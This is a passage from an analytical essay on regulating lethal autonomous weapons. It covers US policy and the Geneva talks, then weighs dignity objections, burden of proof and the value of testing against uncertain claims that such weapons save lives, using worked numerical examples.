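Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected do not need the senior review, and neither do some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks. Such defences can still kill the wrong people, as the Patriot battery did in 2003. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover software that only recommends targets. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must tell Congress about any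 waiver and report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) discussed the directive's definitions in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the 2023 text remains the latest version that outsiders can confirm. The memorandum calls for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for rigorous testing. It also ordered standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days. Those methods could include giving trained soldiers the same test as the machine, but the memorandum does not call for this.

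Military doctrine is already moving towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision of the targeting rules that foresees systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. The revision acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions.

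Under the directive, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether the autonomous weapons it oversees have met the standards for realistic testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its earlier size. He said this would remove duplicated work. The armed services still run their own tests, but they also want the weapons, so losing independent reviewers matters more than it might seem from the number of posts cut.

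A separate team that promotes responsible use of AI has similar problems. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says the team had permission to hire ten people but had filled only three of the posts as of February 2026. The article covers a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials from 10 of more than 300 military AI projects. Six had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to give a reliable rate, and some were at an early stage, but monitoring is easiest to arrange before a system is in use.

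Congress may add its own rules. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that in June a Senate committee approved a defence bill that emphasises human judgement and responsibility. The bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

### The talks in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate one. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that they agreed on 21 November to spend two years developing an international instrument. A group of government experts will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

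Decisions under the convention need consensus, so one country can block a proposal. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Until the experts finish their work, each country will keep deciding for itself what evidence to require before a weapon may be used.

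The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that directly target people. Under the ban on unpredictable weapons, a state would need evidence, such as test results, that it can foresee what its weapon will do. The ban on targeting people would apply even to weapons shown to perform better than humans.

### How strict the rules should be

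A demanding test delays good systems as well as bad ones. Hegseth made this argument about weapons that shoot down drones in a memo he signed on 28 September 2026. Poor defences put troops at risk, as when a drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan in January 2024. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* explains that commanders must now weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a weapon. Lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. One service cannot repeat another's safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he issued a corrected copy of the memo in November.

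Much of this is reasonable, since reviewing the same evidence twice protects nobody. But an official who rejects a request has to sign an explanation and send it to the task force that coordinates the reviews. If approval requires less paperwork than refusal, officials have a reason to approve doubtful cases. The memo also allows interim approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk. This can be a good compromise if somebody collects data in the meantime and can withdraw the approval.

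In a letter to Hegseth about the update of Directive 3000.09, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) made the opposite case, warning that weaker safeguards and rushed reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also thought an enemy might trick a hastily introduced weapon into killing civilians in an allied country so that the country would close its bases to American forces.

Either side can be right about a particular system. Suppose a system would prevent 50 deaths a year if it works as its maker claims, and would cause 50 extra deaths a year if it does not. Keeping it out of use during a one-year trial would mean 50 more deaths if the claim is true and 50 fewer if it is false. Allowing it at once would have the opposite results, and if the claim is false, the extra deaths would continue until somebody noticed the problem.

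How quickly a system's errors are noticed differs greatly between fields. Injury crashes can expose a bad software update within weeks, so a regulator with good crash data can require less evidence before release. Missed cancers take much longer to count, and courts and armies may never learn of many of their errors. The case for requiring strong evidence before release is therefore strongest in courts and war, but American courts need no outside approval to use a risk score, and armed forces approve their own weapons.

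## Weighing an uncertain gain in lives against a dignity objection

Whether to ban even weapons that outperform soldiers, as the Red Cross wants for those that target people, depends on how much the dignity objection counts when lives are at stake. People can hold the objection in three forms:

- Absolute: a machine should not decide whom to kill, however many lives it would save.
- Threshold: a machine should not decide whom to kill unless it would save enough lives, and beyond that point the prohibition gives way.
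- Weighted: letting a machine decide is a moral cost, which counts alongside lives and everything else.

Asaro comes closest to the absolute form of the dignity objection. He writes that "no measure of performance" would make a machine an acceptable replacement for a human when officials decide about a person's rights, and he applies the same principle to killing in war. The computer scientist Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, reports that Heyns (2017) also opposed autonomous weapons, even law-abiding ones. He argued that the target becomes an object to destroy, with no chance to appeal to an enemy's humanity, and that the people in whose name the machine kills lose the opportunity to make a moral decision.

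It is less clear whether the philosopher Sparrow's objection in *Robots and respect* (2016) is absolute. He calls autonomous weapons "evil in themselves", but he concedes that his argument is weaker than critics of the weapons might like, and that the case for the weapons depends partly on how one weighs consequences against duties. A threshold is one way to weigh them, although Sparrow does not propose one. Many people already apply thresholds to other prohibitions. For example, they believe it is wrong to torture an innocent person to save two others, but might accept it to save a city.

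Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, make the argument that best fits the weighted form. They imagine a racist who joins the army because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity, but kills only legitimate targets. Something is wrong with his killings even though he breaks no rule. They argue that a machine cannot act for the right reasons either, so its decisions would be deficient in at least one respect, even if they matched or surpassed a human's in every other. A benefit in another respect could outweigh that defect. Sharkey also treats dignity as one reason among many for a ban, and "not the most compelling". She relies more on her view that machines cannot understand a battlefield well enough to obey the law, and does not propose trading dignity for lives.

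The threshold and weighted forms both accept a machine that saves enough lives, but they can lead to different conclusions when an army uses the machine more. Suppose each killing that a machine decides on does a dignity harm equal to a tenth of a life, and the machine saves 6 lives for every 100 such killings. On the weighted view, the harm equals 10 lives per 100 killings, so it exceeds the gain however much the army uses the machine. If the threshold is 10 lives saved in total, the machine falls short after 100 killings but passes after 200, when it has saved 12 lives. The army could then make the machine acceptable just by killing more people with it, so a sensible threshold has to be a rate. The examples below assume a fixed amount of use, so they can use a threshold in lives saved per year.

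### Evidence and the absolute form

If the dignity objection is absolute, proof that a machine would save 20 lives, or even 20,000, does not answer it. Evidence of the machine's mistakes does not strengthen the objection either, though it may support a separate argument. Heyns mixed the two arguments. One of his reasons was that nobody would be accountable for the machine's mistakes, and that reason weakens as mistakes become rarer.

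Evidence about how people decide still matters, because the absolute form requires a human to make the decision, not just be present. Asaro wants that person to have training, information and time to think, and to answer for the decision. He warns that someone approving a stream of targets on a screen may be no better than an automaton. The Israeli officers who reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name Lavender produced probably fail his test. Anyone who holds the absolute form should oppose that practice too, and needs to find out how human review works in a real war.

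A harder problem is whether the machine is the one that kills. Sparrow starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that even in war, whatever we do to people intentionally must be aimed at them as persons. If a robot decides whom to kill, nobody stands in that relation to the person it kills. But a robot is not a moral agent, so it may be more accurate to call it a tool of the officer who launches it. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a building 1,000 kilometres away doesn't know whom it will kill either, and a mine kills whoever sets it off. Anyone who condemns autonomous weapons on this ground must also condemn cruise missiles and mines, or explain the difference.

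Sparrow argues that sending a robot to kill people expresses contempt, because it treats them like vermin. He compares it with mutilating an enemy's corpse, which causes the dead person no pain but is still a war crime. He cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill, as evidence that people see it this way.

What counts as contempt depends partly on convention, and conventions change. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, expect the hostility to fade as robots become ordinary, just as shoppers got used to self-checkout tills and soldiers to artillery. Sparrow accepts that his argument would no longer hold if this happened, but suspects that outrage will grow instead. There is little evidence for either forecast. If Sparrow is right about convention, the objection depends on public attitudes, even if it does not depend on the machine's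 accuracy.

### Twenty lives or six

Uncertainty matters much more for the threshold and weighted forms. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its machine would save 20 lives a year compared with soldiers. Based on the evidence, there is a 60% chance that the claim is true, a 30% chance that the machine makes no difference and a 10% chance that it causes 60 more deaths a year than soldiers would.

| Possibility | Chance | Lives saved per year | Chance × lives |
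|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 60% | 20 | 12 |
| No difference | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| The machine costs lives | 10% | −60 | −6 |
| Expected gain | | | 6 |

Now suppose that avoiding the affront to dignity is worth 10 lives a year. The claimed gain of 20 lives would justify using the machine, but the expected gain based on the evidence is only 6, which is not enough. Somebody can therefore believe that saving lives may outweigh dignity and that this machine is probably better than soldiers, and still consistently reject it.

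Doubt about the claim changes the answer only for people who value dignity at between 6 and 20 lives. Someone who values it at 3 lives should accept the machine despite the doubt, and someone who values it at 30 should reject it even if the claim is true.

The small chance of disaster lowers the expected gain more than the larger chance of no difference does. If new evidence raised the chance that the claim is true from 60% to 70%, and lowered the chance of no difference to 20%, the expected gain would rise only to 8. If it instead ruled out the disaster and moved its 10% to "no difference", the expected gain would rise to 12, enough to justify the machine. But ordinary tests are least likely to reveal what could cause the disaster, such as a rare fault or an enemy's new trick.

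Nobody has measured what dignity is worth in lives, and the figure of 10 is only an illustration. Researchers could ask people how much extra risk they would accept to have a human decide. Simpson and Müller think many people might prefer a higher risk of death at human hands to a lower risk from a robot, much as some shoppers would rather pay a higher price than a lower one that includes tax.

Such answers would need careful use. Brian Williams, who wrote a book on American drone strikes, claims that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred the drones to the Pakistani army's more destructive operations. Sparrow replies that this is hardly free consent, since the civilians must choose between two threats and may bear no responsibility for the war. His reply shows that a preference for robots would not give an army permission to use them, but it leaves open whether the preference shows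 how much the people at risk care about who decides.

The weighted form must also include the harm to dignity from the alternative. Sharkey describes three views of whether autonomous weapons offend dignity in a way that other weapons do not. The first holds that all war offends dignity, and the second that any weapon causing extreme suffering does. Only the third singles out machines, because they cannot value the lives they take. If the machine's harm to dignity is weighted as equal to 10 lives a year and that of soldiers with bombs as equal to 7, the machine adds only 3, and an expected gain of 6 lives would justify using it. On the third view, killings by soldiers lack this harm, so the expected gain would have to outweigh the full 10.

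### What a threshold demands

A threshold of 10 lives can mean that the expected gain must be at least 10, or that the machine must be likely enough to save at least 10. These two tests can give different results. The table compares the machine above with one that is unlikely to work but would save many lives if it did.

| Machine | Possible results per year | Expected gain | Chance of saving at least 10 |
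|---|---|---|---|
| The machine above | 60%: saves 20; 30%: no difference; 10%: costs 60 | 6 | 60% |
| The long shot | 30%: saves 60; 70%: no difference | 18 | 30% |

A government that requires an expected gain of at least 10 lives will reject the machine above and accept the long shot. If it instead requires that a machine be more likely than not to save at least 10 lives, it will do the opposite. If it requires a 90% probability of saving that many, it will reject both.

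Probability alone is a poor guide because it ignores how bad the failures are. If the machine's bad outcome were 600 additional deaths instead of 60, it would still have a 60% chance of saving at least 10 lives, but on average it would cause 48 additional deaths a year. Expected gain alone is also a poor guide because it can be large even when success is very unlikely. A machine with a 1% chance of saving 2,000 lives has an expected gain of 20, yet it would almost certainly wrong the people it killed without saving anyone. Somebody who takes the dignity objection seriously might reasonably demand both a large enough expected gain and a good chance of achieving it.

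The philosopher Seth Lazar (2018) examined a similar choice in *In Dubious Battle*, a paper on how people who believe in moral constraints on killing should act when they don't know all the facts. He rejects the rule that killing is permissible whenever it is likely enough to satisfy the constraints and prefers an approach closer to expected value. The example of the machine that might lose 600 lives supports his view, at least against a rule based on probability alone.

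### Gains that shrink and faults that spread

The figure of 20 lives may be too high, because published gains tend to shrink when somebody repeats the test. Developers promote the systems that did best, and some of those were lucky. Suppose 20 machines are all as good as soldiers, and random error in each machine's test has a standard deviation of 10 lives a year. On average, the machine with the best result would appear to save about 19 lives a year. A second test of that machine would, on average, show no gain.

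If true gains average zero across machines of this kind, and both true gains and test errors follow a normal distribution, the best estimate is

estimated gain = measured gain × *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the true gains and *e* that of the test errors. If both are 10, a machine that appears to save 20 lives probably saves about 10. A more precise test would need less correction. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes, for example, did not shrink as its driverless miles grew. An analyst who has already allowed for lucky results in the 60% should not reduce the gain again.

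Copies of one machine also share its faults. Suppose an army can buy ten copies of the machine above, or ten different machines with the same odds and unrelated faults. The expected gain is 60 lives a year either way. The ten copies succeed or fail together, so they have a 10% chance of causing 600 extra deaths. The ten different machines would cause that many only if all ten failed, and the chance of that is one in ten billion.

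Yet an army that chose whichever purchase was more likely to meet the threshold would buy the copies, even though a single fault in them could cause a catastrophe. For ten machines, the threshold is 100 lives saved a year. The copies have a 60% chance of reaching it and the different machines only about 38%, because a failure in one of the different machines usually cancels much of what the others save. The expected gain is the same for both purchases, so an army that considered only that would need a separate reason to avoid the risk of catastrophe, such as the view that 600 deaths from one fault are worse than 600 unrelated deaths.

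### When soldiers gain and civilians bear the errors

A total also doesn't show whether some people are put at greater risk to save others. Suppose a machine saves 25 soldiers a year because they no longer have to fight, but kills 5 more civilians on the other side than the soldiers would have killed. It saves 20 lives overall, but Simpson and Müller, who defend killer robots in general, would still reject it. They think the central question is whether the weapons impose a fair risk on non-combatants, not how many lives they save in total.

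They start from the engineering idea that every system has a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability it ought to have. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys a well-built bridge, the deaths may be nobody's fault, because a stronger bridge would have wasted resources needed elsewhere. Similarly, if morality does not demand perfection from a robot, an army might permissibly use one that attacked one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, and nobody would be to blame for the non-combatants' deaths.

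Sparrow suggests the standard for protecting non-combatants may be perfection. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by pointing out that other soldiers kill three. Simpson and Müller reply with the philosopher James Lenman's Precaution Thesis, which requires anyone who imposes a risk to take all reasonable precautions for the safety of each person affected, in a way they could justify to that person. Suppose 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 would be expected to die. The table shows four ways of reducing the risk, the first two from Lenman and the others added by Simpson and Müller.

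| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F causes fewer deaths than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before for the sake of everybody else. The Precaution Thesis rules F out. G also distributes risk unequally, but it makes everyone safer than before. H would be fairer than G and cause the same number of deaths. Simpson and Müller argue that good killer robots would be like G, because the attacker's soldiers would face no risk and the other side's non-combatants would face less. They think nothing like H is available in this case.

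They compare the robots to a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam might collapse, but the villagers are still better off if a collapse is less likely to drown them than the floods were. By the same reasoning, the robots must put non-combatants at less risk than an all-human army would, and that risk must be as low as technology allows. Both conditions are necessary for using the robots, but not sufficient.

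Simpson and Müller expect some robots to pass, especially in the air, underwater, in space or where almost nobody lives. But in places with hardly any civilians, soldiers would also kill few by mistake, so robots could save few civilian lives there. Simpson and Müller leave open whether robots in general would lower the risk. Their argument shows which facts would matter, but those facts are often missing.

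Suppose soldiers would kill 100 out of a million non-combatants each year, and the figures in the 20-lives example refer only to those non-combatants. The machine would then kill 94 on average, so it lowers each person's expected risk and passes the first condition. This differs from the earlier result, where a dignity cost of 10 outweighed the expected gain, because Simpson and Müller give that cost no lasting weight.

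However, this result depends heavily on the estimated chance that the machine costs lives. The expected gain would become a loss if that chance were above about 18% instead of 10%, with the other two possibilities still in a ratio of two to one. The army that wants the machine usually makes this estimate, and the people at risk cannot check it. If the army has to justify the risk to each of them, it should arguably have to show them evidence that they, too, could accept.

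A lower average can also hide a policy like F. Sparrow notes that in many war zones, men who are not fighters carry weapons as a matter of honour. Suppose 100,000 of the million non-combatants do so.

| Non-combatants | Number | Killed by soldiers | Killed by the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry a weapon | 100,000 | 10 | 30 |
| Carry no weapon | 900,000 | 90 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 100 | 80 |

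The machine kills 20 fewer people but triples the risk to those who carry a weapon. To meet the Precaution Thesis, an army would have to measure the risk to each such group, which takes much more data than counting total deaths.

The second condition may be harder to meet than the first. Simpson and Müller compare an all-human force with one that includes robots, but an army could instead use remote operators advised by the same software. If those operators would kill fewer non-combatants than the robots, the robots do not bring the risk as low as technology allows, even if they kill fewer than soldiers on the ground would.

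The dam also differs from a war because the council that built it did not cause the floods, whereas an attacking army causes the danger it then offers to reduce. Simpson and Müller also take seriously the objection that robots make wars more likely. If they do, the right comparison for some civilians is with no war.

Simpson and Müller's account of blame also depends on measurement. One patient's hallucinations cannot show whether an anti-malarial drug is as safe as it should be, because that depends on how many patients have them. Likewise, one wrongful killing by a robot cannot show whether the death was within the rate that morality allows or was somebody's fault, because that depends on how often the robot makes such mistakes. Simpson and Müller therefore want governments to license these weapons only after thorough tests, and hold governments to blame if they fail to regulate them. Their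 slogan is "Regulate; don't ban", but existing reviews of weapons do not clearly meet their demands.

### How doubt can add to the disrespect

Uncertainty may affect dignity as well as the gain in lives. In *Risky Killing*, Lazar (2019) argues that, other things being equal, killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was that the victim would be innocent. Suppose two soldiers each kill a farmer they took for a fighter. One soldier was 99% sure the victim was a fighter, and the other was 60% sure. On Lazar's view, the second killing is a greater wrong, and not just a more blameworthy one, because the second soldier showed less respect for the victim's life.

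If Lazar is right, doubt about a poorly tested machine weakens an army's case for using it, because the doubt lowers the expected gain in lives and may also increase the disrespect. In the 20-lives example, a weight of 10 for the dignity objection might be right for a machine with a known low error rate but too low for one whose error rate is unknown.

The same argument can count in a machine's favour. Soldiers often fire when they are far from sure, and a machine that fired only when its confidence was at least 99% would take fewer such risks, provided that confidence was accurate. An army would need evidence that it was. On Lazar's view, the probabilities that matter are those the killer sincerely and sanely holds, so an army that trusted the manufacturer's claims might seem to show more respect than one that ran tests and discovered doubts. Avoiding this awkward result would require adding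 a duty to investigate before killing.

### The hard case

A defender of autonomous weapons could object that doubting whether a machine would save lives avoids the hard question, which is whether it would be wrong to use a machine that did save, say, 20 lives a year.

The complaint is fair when the subject is a moral principle. For instance, *The moral case for the development of autonomous weapon systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that if such weapons could reliably obey the laws of war, there would be strong moral reasons to use them. Critics can't refute this by pointing out that present weapons are unreliable. They have to decide whether they would still object to a reliable one. Those who wouldn't were objecting to errors, and those who would should say whether saving any number of lives would change their minds.

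Imagining the reliable weapon also reveals disagreements that better data on error rates would not settle, such as whether it is good to relieve soldiers of the burden of killing. The Blog of the APA counts it as a benefit that fewer young soldiers would bear moral guilt for killing, but Heyns thought a human should bear the burden of each death.

But the blog's conclusion is conditional, so even a successful argument for a perfect weapon is not yet a reason to buy an untested one.

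Opponents can also avoid the hard question, by always asking for more evidence without saying how much would be enough. Sharkey bases her case for a ban mainly on what machines cannot do, and doubts that they will ever understand human behaviour well enough. Anyone who relies on that argument should be prepared to give it up for any particular use in which a machine passes a demanding test.

People's reactions to imagined cases may also overstate how much they value dignity. Someone told to imagine a perfectly reliable killer robot may still remember computers that failed, so part of their revulsion may be a fear of errors. If a government treated all public hostility to such robots as an objection about dignity, and also included a 10% chance of disaster in its estimate of lives saved, it would count some of that fear twice.

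## Who has to prove what, and when to gather more evidence

Anyone who asks for more evidence should say how much would be enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this is partly a moral question. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, the claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison needs stronger evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

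Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. A superiority claim carries this risk in both directions. An army that accepts a false claim may get a machine that kills more people than its soldiers would, and an army that refuses a true one keeps soldiers who kill more people than the machine would. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *B* the benefit of accepting it if it is true, and *H* the harm of accepting it if it is false. Accepting the claim does more good than harm on average if

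*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, which means *p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

If acting on a false claim would cause 60 deaths and acting on a true one would save 20 lives, the army should be more than 75% sure the claim is true before acting on it. If acting on a false claim would cause only 5 deaths, being 20% sure is enough.

Setting a test's pass mark involves a similar choice. Suppose a machine saves either 20 lives a year or none, and a trial measures the gain with some random error.

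| Standard error of the trial | Measured gain needed to pass | Useless machines that pass | Good machines that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lives | 16.4 lives | 5% | 36% |
| 10 lives | 10 lives | 16% | 16% |
| 5 lives | 10 lives | 2% | 2% |

Moving the pass mark makes researchers less likely to accept a false claim or less likely to reject a true one, but increases the risk of the other error. To reduce both, they need a better trial, and halving the standard error takes about four times as much data. The philosopher Douglas makes the same point in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* about testing toxic chemicals on animals. A two-year cancer study of just 200 rats cost about $3 million.

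Some philosophers argue that scientists should only report how likely a claim is and let others decide whether it is likely enough to accept. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 60% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 60%, which could also be wrong. His answer is not very convincing, since a ministry can do more with an honest estimate of 60% than with a yes or no. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

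Douglas gives a better reason to think that scientists cannot leave every value judgment to others. They make choices during a study that readers of the final number cannot undo. In a 1978 study, researchers gave rats dioxin. Pathologists examined the rats' liver slides at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours. In the 1990 review, which the paper industry had requested, seven experts settled their disagreements by majority vote. Dioxin looks safer if pathologists count every borderline growth as harmless than if they count every one as cancer. Researchers who test a targeting system must likewise decide whether to count a blurred figure who may be carrying a rifle as armed. They could publish the results both ways.

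### The machine must prove itself

On one view, whoever wants to introduce a machine has to show that it is better, and people should keep deciding until then. A new machine may fail in ways that nobody has seen, and its copies will repeat the failure wherever they are used. Going back may also be hard, because an army that has dismissed its analysts cannot replace them quickly. The manufacturer usually has the data and money for tests, which the people at risk lack.

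Environmentalists make a similar argument about pollution. In the 1998 Wingspread Declaration, a group of scientists, officials and activists stated that the proponent of a possibly harmful activity should bear the burden of proof. This is a strong version of the precautionary principle, the idea that society should guard against a possible harm before anyone has proved it.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong version of the principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, in the worst case, keeping the old limit on arsenic in American drinking water would kill more than 100 people a year. The proposed stricter limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as five lives. Sunstein adds that large expenses can also harm people's health. Similarly, a rule against any decision-maker that might kill innocent people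 would forbid both the machine and the soldiers.

People who want the burden of proof to fall on the machine can avoid this problem by placing it only on what is new. But they then need a reason to favour what is old, and that reason may be only status quo bias. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines this bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. It describes a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. About 60% of each group preferred the combination of price and reliability they already had, and only about 6% preferred the other group's.

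Bostrom and Ord test for the bias by imagining the opposite change. Suppose an official opposes letting machines decide on a larger share of attacks. If the official would also oppose a smaller share, they should explain why today's share is the best. A campaigner who wants to ban autonomous weapons passes the test easily, because they would welcome a smaller share. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord think, and that they overlooked one way to meet its burden of proof.

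The official might answer that change is risky. Bostrom and Ord accept this answer only if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains. The machine in the earlier example would probably save 20 lives a year but might lose 60. Its expected gains are 12 lives and its expected losses 6, so uncertainty about how many lives it would save or lose is not enough to favour the soldiers. The test covers only consequences, and Bostrom and Ord leave open whether other moral constraints apply, so it does not show bias in someone who prefers soldiers for the sake of dignity.

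### The better estimate should win

On a second view, the army should choose whichever option looks better on the present evidence, without favoring the one it already uses. Nobody measured the error rates of judges or soldiers before giving them power over other people, so it seems arbitrary to demand proof only for the machine. People can also die while the army waits for more evidence, and an army that insists on 95% certainty will reject a machine that is 90% likely to be better.

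However, this view treats a careful measurement and a guess alike. In the example, the expected gain depends heavily on the 10% chance of disaster, which is a guess. An army that always acts on the best estimate also gives manufacturers a reason to supply optimistic estimates. Analysts can correct for this, but the decision may then depend on the size of the correction. The lack of data on soldiers is also a weak argument for the machine, because nobody can be confident that the machine's error rate is lower than the soldiers' without measuring how often soldiers make errors.

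### The burden should depend on the case

Sunstein does not object to weaker forms of precaution, which match the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence regulation. An agency could introduce a machine in similar steps, requiring stronger evidence at each one. It could first run the machine without acting on its output, then let it advise people, and only later let it decide alone.

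On this third view, the evidence required also depends on how much harm a mistake would do, whether the harm is reversible, and whether the people exposed to the risk agreed to it. A court can release someone it jailed because of a bad risk score, though it cannot give back the lost weeks, whereas a killing is irreversible. Passengers in a driverless taxi chose to ride in it, but the pedestrians it passes have not agreed to the risk.

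A standard this flexible can support almost any conclusion. An opponent can argue that high stakes call for caution, and a manufacturer can reply that they call for speed, since people will die if the army refuses a good machine. Neither argument follows from the formula above. If an army buys ten times as many machines, the harm of a false claim (*H*) and the benefit of a true one (*B*) both become ten times as large, so the required probability stays the same. It rises only if *H* grows faster than *B*, as it might when the machines share a fault or nobody can undo the damage.

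Letting the burden of proof depend on the case is much harder to abuse if the agency publishes its estimates of *H* and *B*, and the evidence it will require, before it sees any results. With that addition, it is the most defensible of the three views, because the agency neither assumes that the present deciders are good enough nor takes the manufacturer's estimate at face value.

### Following the machine only where it is safe

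Ben-Michael and colleagues expressed a burden of proof as a mathematical rule when they analysed the Dane County bail trial. For each type of case *x*, let *U*(*x*) be the largest amount by which the algorithm could do worse than the judge, given the missing outcomes. In its simplest form, the rule is to follow the algorithm where *U*(*x*) is below zero and leave every other case to the judge.

The invented figures below compare this worst-case rule with choosing by the expected result. A negative number means the algorithm makes fewer errors than the judge.

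| Type of case | Range the data allow, per year | Best estimate | Worst-case rule | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −40 to −5 | −20 | Algorithm | Algorithm |
| B | −60 to +10 | −30 | Judge | Algorithm |
| C | −10 to +50 | +20 | Judge | Judge |

A court that uses the worst-case rule can expect 20 fewer errors a year and is certain of at least 5 fewer. A court that chooses by the expected result can expect 50 fewer, but might get 5 more. In type B cases, the worst-case court gives up an expected reduction of 30 errors to avoid a possible increase of 10. But it doesn't need a best estimate, which has to rest on assumptions about the missing outcomes.

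Most people's attitude to risk lies between the two rules. Sunstein notes that most would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble's expected loss is only $19.80. This preference may justify giving a disaster extra weight, but a pure worst-case rule ignores probability. Someone following it would reject the machine in the 20-lives example even if the chance of losing 60 lives fell from 10% to 0.01%.

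The rule also protects whatever is already in place, whether human or machine. In an earlier analysis of the same trial, *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021) looked for better versions of the county's scoring formula, using the existing one as the baseline. The formula gives arrestees points for facts such as a violent current charge, and flags anyone with at least four points as a risk for violent crime. When the researchers assumed that a new violent crime did little enough harm, they could safely classify arrestees as lower risk. When they assumed it did a lot of harm, they kept the existing rule. They also kept the existing recommendations on cash bail, because the data were too noisy to support a change.

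The choice of baseline can therefore determine whether a county uses the judge or the score. If needless cash bail and a missed offender count as equally bad, the trial's data on new crimes do not show which does better overall. Under the worst-case rule, a county that had to use one of them for every case would then keep its judge, or keep the score if the score had been deciding cases for years.

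### What it is worth to find out first

An army can look for more evidence before deciding whether to use a machine, instead of adopting it now or refusing it forever. The table uses the 20-lives example again, with the affront to dignity counted as equal to 10 lives a year.

| Choice | Claim true (60%) | No difference (30%) | Machine costs lives (10%) | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
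| Use the machine now | 10 | −10 | −70 | −4 |
| Refuse it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learn the truth, then decide | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

An army that knew whether the claim was true would use the machine only if it was, so its expected net value would be 60% of 10, or 6 lives a year. Without more evidence, its best choice is to refuse the machine, which has a net value of 0. The difference of 6 lives a year is the value of information, the most that the army should give up to learn the truth.

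The value of learning whether the claim is true depends on how much a person values dignity. Someone who values it at 30 lives would refuse the machine even if the claim were true, so learning the answer is worth nothing to their decision. The same goes for someone who holds the absolute form of the dignity objection. Learning the answer is worth most, 8.4 lives a year, to someone who values dignity at 6 lives, because on present evidence they are exactly undecided.

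Real trials reveal less than the whole truth. Suppose a trial passes 80% of machines that save 20 lives and 20% of those that make no difference. With dignity valued at 10, the worth of the trial depends on how often it also passes a machine that costs lives:

- If it passes 5% of them, the trial is worth about 3.9 lives a year.
- If it passes 50%, the trial is worth 0.7.
- If it passes 80%, the trial is worth nothing, because the army should refuse the machine even after a pass.

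A trial that is good at confirming ordinary skill but bad at finding rare disasters may therefore not be worth running.

The harm from delay also matters. Suppose an army gives dignity no weight, and a one-year trial would reveal the truth but keep the machine out of use. The army loses an expected 6 lives during the trial and then saves an expected 12 a year instead of 6, so the trial is worthwhile if the machine would otherwise stay in use for more than two years. But if a year of ordinary use would also reveal the truth, and the army could then withdraw the machine, it should start now. Driverless taxis come close to this situation for injury crashes. An army that values dignity at 10 lives should still wait, because the first year of use would have an expected net value of −4.

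### When a trial is permissible

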